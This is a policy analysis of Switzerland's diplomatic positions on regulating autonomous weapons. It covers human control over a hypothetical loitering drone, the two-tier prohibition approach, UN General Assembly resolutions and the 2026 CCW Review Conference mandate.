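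In a hypothetical example, an army launches a loitering weapon, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The army allows it to strike air-defence radars for 30 minutes inside a square 10 kilometres across.

The limits on the weapon are the list of radar signals it may attack, the boundary of the square, and a timer that makes it land or destroy itself. Restricting the targets to radars helps a lot. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that military radars and other objects that are military by nature are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike than, say, a requisitioned bus, and it asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to such targets. But the signal identifies only the radar, so a radar parked beside a clinic still matches the list. The commander's knowledge of who is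 near a radar in the middle of the square may also be out of date for most of the flight, because a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can get there from the edge in five minutes. A five-minute timer would reduce this problem, but the crew could then switch off the radar and wait.

Limits on the surroundings mean choosing an area with no clinic in it, attacking at an hour when the road is empty, or keeping civilians out. These limits work well over open sea or desert but badly in enemy territory, where the army does not control the roads, the enemy decides where to put its radars, and a warning to civilians would also reach the radar crew.

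The operator watches a video feed and can call off the dive. If the dive takes 20 seconds, the operator may have time to notice a clinic, but an operator supervising five weapons that all dive at once has only four seconds for each. The enemy may also jam the link, so the designers must decide in advance whether a weapon that loses contact carries on without the operator's control or aborts, which would let anyone with a jammer defeat it.

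Combining the measures helps because they mostly fail for different reasons. A well-chosen square makes up for a sensor that cannot recognise a clinic. But some failures can have the same cause. Jamming, for example, could both cut the video link and confuse the satellite navigation that keeps the weapon inside its square. If the square contains a town and the link is unreliable, the commander cannot adequately foresee or limit the effects and should not launch, although the same weapon might be lawful over the sea.

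### Who decides on the strike

In the example, nobody picked the radar that the weapon hit. An engineer defined the class of target, a tester approved the system, the commander chose the square and the operator did not intervene. Each of them could blame another. Switzerland's 2026 position does not require a person to approve every strike, although its 2022 language about humans making the decisions sounds as if it does. The relevant decision is the commander's choice to launch within known limits, and the commander is responsible for it.

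That is reasonable for one drone and 30 minutes, but much less convincing for a weapon that searches for targets for a month and strikes 200 times. Ireland told the GGE that a judgement made once, before activation, becomes "progressively less meaningful" as the weapon goes on operating. Ireland, Portugal and the ICRC wanted to keep a limit on the number of engagements among the listed measures. In den Bosch had proposed deleting it, with support from Turkey, which said that a fixed number is poorly suited to coordinated operations with several platforms. Ireland had the better case, since a cap is the most direct way to prevent one decision from covering an entire campaign. Switzerland did not mention the cap in its statement on these paragraphs.

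Keeping an operator involved does not necessarily ensure human control. Switzerland warned in September 2025 that the speed of AI can defy human control. An operator with four seconds to decide will mostly approve whatever the machine proposes. Bangladesh feared that indirect control could leave human involvement "merely remote or procedural". According to the United Nations transcript, Peru welcomed the provisions on automation bias in the GGE's near-final draft. A stricter approach would count an operator's approval as control only where the operator has the time and information to refuse. Where that is impossible, the commander has to rely on tighter limits set in advance, which go out of date.

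Air defence is the hardest case for any strict test. Ireland proposed that humans retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that incoming threats may leave only seconds, too few for a person to intervene meaningfully, and that the wording seemed to imply constant human control. Ireland had expressly ruled out constant direct control and said that existing military practice already met its standard. The Irish test would allow air defence systems if "operation" means the whole period a system is running rather than each interception, because a ship's crew that cannot veto every interception of a missile salvo can still switch the system off when an airliner approaches. Switzerland showed interest in the Irish proposal, and its own acceptance of indirect control also leaves room for such systems. Campaigners do not insist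 on more than this in principle, and Human Rights Watch (2025) agrees that "absolute human control is not required".

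## The push for new rules on autonomous weapons

The "prohibitions and restrictions" that Baeriswyl mentioned in July 2023 match what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. Switzerland has pursued this approach in the General Assembly in New York, where large majorities want new rules but cannot impose them, and in the CCW in Geneva, where a single state can block them.

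### The two-tier approach

In its May 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, Switzerland listed three classes of weapon to prohibit:

- weapons that are not reliable or predictable enough to carry out the commander's intent, or that could operate outside their defined parameters;
- weapons whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires, for example because nobody can sufficiently restrict when they use force and how much;
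- weapons that armed forces could not otherwise use in accordance with international law, including human rights law.

Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but states would have to keep them under human control and limit their parameters and the situations in which they are used. The radar-hunting drone described earlier would probably fall into this category, since its target list, timer and ten-kilometre square are limits of this kind.

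The third class of prohibited weapons only restates existing law, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful to use. The other two classes are more useful because they name defects that a weapons reviewer can look for before anyone fires the weapon. The Swiss proposal also covers development and deployment, not only use. But Switzerland does not say how reliable a weapon must be, so two reviewers could still disagree about the same weapon.

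In August 2024, Julien Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, proposed to the GGE a ban on any autonomous weapon that lacks appropriate control or human judgement (Thöni, 2024, *Remarks by the Swiss delegation*). The ban would also cover weapons with effects that people cannot adequately predict, rely on, trace or explain, and systems that can set their own objectives, or change their programme or mission without human validation. These proposals go well beyond the May list. A strict explainability test could rule out many weapons that rely on neural networks, because even a network's makers often cannot say why it produced a particular output.

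Neither Swiss list includes a general prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC has called for one since 2021, and so has Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. They argue that a sensor cannot reliably recognise surrender, and that a machine should not select a human being to kill. Switzerland starts from compliance with IHL and would have difficulty reaching the same result on that basis, because enemy fighters are lawful targets. A weapon that could attack them and reliably spare anyone who surrendered would pass all three of the May tests, so the case for prohibiting it is ethical.

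### New York: resolution 78/241 and its successors

In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons. Austria introduced the draft, and Switzerland calls itself "a lead sponsor". The Assembly stressed an "urgent need" to address concerns about these weapons. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on those concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report back within a year. The resolution did not prohibit any weapon or open negotiations.

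The Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, votes on such drafts before the full Assembly does. The committee figures below come from the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own news reports: *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Each entry gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions.

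| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Set up talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |

Support fell from 164 votes to 152 in 2023, mostly because ten fewer states voted in the full Assembly. Russia and India voted against the resolution. In October 2026, 163 states supported the fourth text in the series, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Switzerland sponsored and voted for the first resolution. It almost certainly voted for the later ones too, because they call for much the same things as its delegates do in Geneva.

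The report requested by the first resolution, A/79/88, appeared in summer 2024 and repeated Guterres's call for a binding treaty by 2026. Thöni praised it as "strong and comprehensive" and said it should inform the GGE's work. Switzerland had been more reserved about the deadline in its submission, which "takes note" of the joint call by Guterres and the ICRC's president for a binding instrument by 2026. Diplomats use that phrase to avoid committing themselves. Switzerland itself asked only for "an international instrument", without saying that it should be binding.

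The 2024 resolution let the more than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW take part in the discussions. A year later the Assembly returned the main task to Geneva, which suited Switzerland. In an October 2025 statement to the First Committee, the Swiss FDFA called the GGE's rolling text "an appropriate basis for negotiations on a future instrument" and the CCW the most suitable forum for them. The FDFA also saw a role for New York, saying that autonomous weapons raise problems beyond IHL and armed conflict that need a broader discussion of peace and security.

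### Geneva: the GGE's mandates and its text

The GGE can act only on mandates that the CCW's parties agree by consensus. In December 2021, at the Sixth Review Conference, Switzerland read out a joint statement for itself and 15 other states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and South Africa. The GGE had failed that year in its task of recommending a framework for autonomous weapons. The 16 states said this "disappointed us deeply" and that the mandate for 2022 should have been clearer and more ambitious. They warned that technology could overtake the talks. They also asked states not to abuse the consensus rule, and to invoke it to protect their positions only "when all other avenues are exhausted".

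In 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" in time for the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The elements could therefore end up in a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. The Dutch chair, In den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024, and the group met formally for 30 days on the mandate over three years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Two months later, the annual meeting of the CCW's parties skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

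The non-binding text that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that IHL applies, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. The description depends on what a system can do, so a state cannot avoid it by saying that it designed the weapon for another purpose. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch explained that a commander who sends a weapon against a particular enemy formation has chosen the targets, but a weapon that is left to choose among all objects of a certain class, such as tanks, counts as autonomous.

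The text's prohibitions weakened during the negotiations. In den Bosch deleted one much-debated paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He told the GGE that the matter might return in future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other issues.

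Brazil complained the next week that the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, although every earlier version had, and that it failed to recognise the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of that preparatory meeting, records both complaints. Armenia had welcomed the safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, so they apparently disappeared in the last two days. If Brazil's account is right, the final text lacks explicit versions of the first two Swiss prohibitions and roughly keeps the third, which adds the least to existing law.

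Switzerland had tried to prevent more cuts to the draft. On 3 September its delegation called the draft "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. It said it would judge the text by whether it preserved existing IHL, kept the logic of the two-tier approach, and allowed the talks to move on. Switzerland joined the consensus anyway. Afterwards it welcomed the result but regretted the loss of elements it considered "important and central" to an instrument, and said they should stay under consideration.

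Governments disagreed about whether the text follows the two-tier approach. France and Spain said it did, while Cuba listed the approach among the text's omissions. Campaigners complained that the text does not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people (World Radio Switzerland, *New global accord close to being finalised*). Turkey stated for the record that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

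### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the Review Conference endorse its text and decide what to do next. Switzerland told the preparatory meeting that its objective was "a legally binding instrument within the CCW", although it was open to combining binding and political commitments. This position was much clearer than the one in its 2024 submission. Switzerland also said that renewing the old mandate, or simply continuing to talk, would not match the urgency of the issue.

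The conference opened on 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

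Russia opposes new restrictions and said in September that the GGE should remain "a forum for discussions". In November it objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates negotiated informally to get around the obstruction. These details come from Politico and NPR reports summarised in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

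The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In September it had already asked for a multi-year mandate, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It argued that the GGE had not had time to agree on how existing IHL rules apply to the use of these weapons, or on when states should review modified systems. Those gaps are real, but states could ignore optional guidelines that addressed them.

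The European states were split. Austria, Ireland and Belgium wanted binding rules, and Austria had said that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, close to the combination Switzerland had said it could accept. Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. In the final hours, several supporters of a treaty, including Austria and Brazil, softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

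The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. According to Politico, its final decision gives the GGE until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument under IHL, by consensus, and does not mention a legally binding one. The Swiss foreign ministry described the terms similarly in its release of 21 November, which refers to "a mandate to begin drafting an instrument". Ziegler (2026) reprints the opening of the release in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. In the rest of the release, reported in Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry acknowledged that consensus had ruled out the binding mandate that most states wanted, and said that states would settle the instrument's legal form at the end of the negotiations.

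Thöni chaired the conference and worked out the compromise with Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer Salcedo. Thöni told reporters that multilateral diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results", according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). He was speaking as president of a conference of 128 states, whereas in 2024 he had spoken to the GGE for Switzerland. The ministry gave the national position in its release, calling the outcome a "significant step forward" for humanitarian disarmament but conceding that the main work, completing the instrument, lies ahead.

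The ICRC and the campaigners were much less satisfied. In August, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had called the conference a chance to start negotiating a new CCW protocol, and the ICRC then asked for binding rules within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had demanded a mandate to negotiate, noting that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the result a watered-down mandate that did not genuinely open the way to a binding instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

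The ministry speaks of negotiations, while the ICRC says that states failed to launch them. The word "elaborate" allows both readings. The new mandate improves on the one from 2023, which asked only for elements of an instrument, because the GGE must now draft the instrument itself. It therefore meets Switzerland's condition that the talks should not simply continue as before. Calling it "significant" is generous, though, because Russia and the United States have accepted no obligation to make the result binding, and either can block it in 2028. Thöni said that states still have to work out which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate, so the contents of the two tiers also remain open.

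### The CCW or the General Assembly

Switzerland prefers the CCW because it brings together diplomats, lawyers and military experts, and because the main military powers belong to it. Singapore made the second point most sharply in September, saying that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. CCW parties also set a precedent in 1995 by adopting a protocol that prohibited blinding lasers before any army had used them widely.

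The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions are precedents for negotiating outside the CCW. Supporters negotiated them in 1997 and 2008, after consensus talks had disappointed them, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. In the same October 2025 statement that backed the CCW, Switzerland said it was deeply concerned about recent withdrawals from both treaties. Several of the states leaving the landmine treaty border Russia and cited the threat from it. Their withdrawal supports the Swiss preference for the CCW, because a state is less likely to keep to a treaty that its most dangerous neighbour never joined. But most members have stayed in both treaties, and neither would exist if its supporters had waited for consensus.

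Requiring consensus also causes problems before any final vote. The GGE's text lost its language on reliability and predictability, although many states wanted to keep it, and a week of Russian procedural objections used up time that treaty supporters needed. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. This would stop a single state from blocking the start of negotiations, but the conference would probably still need consensus to adopt anything.

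The route states used for the Arms Trade Treaty may be better. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the finished draft. Within days its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. States could do this with an autonomous weapons instrument in 2028. The military powers would still take part in the drafting, but a single objector could not block adoption. However, those powers might weaken the text before it reached the Assembly, and they could still refuse to join.

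Switzerland and some other supporters of a negotiating mandate have not publicly committed themselves to such a fallback. South Africa, for example, warned in September against moving the talks outside the CCW. This caution may weaken their negotiating position. Russia told the same meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be "counterproductive", which suggests that it values its veto in Geneva. If Switzerland and its partners said now that they would take a blocked text to New York in 2028, Russia would have more reason to compromise before then.
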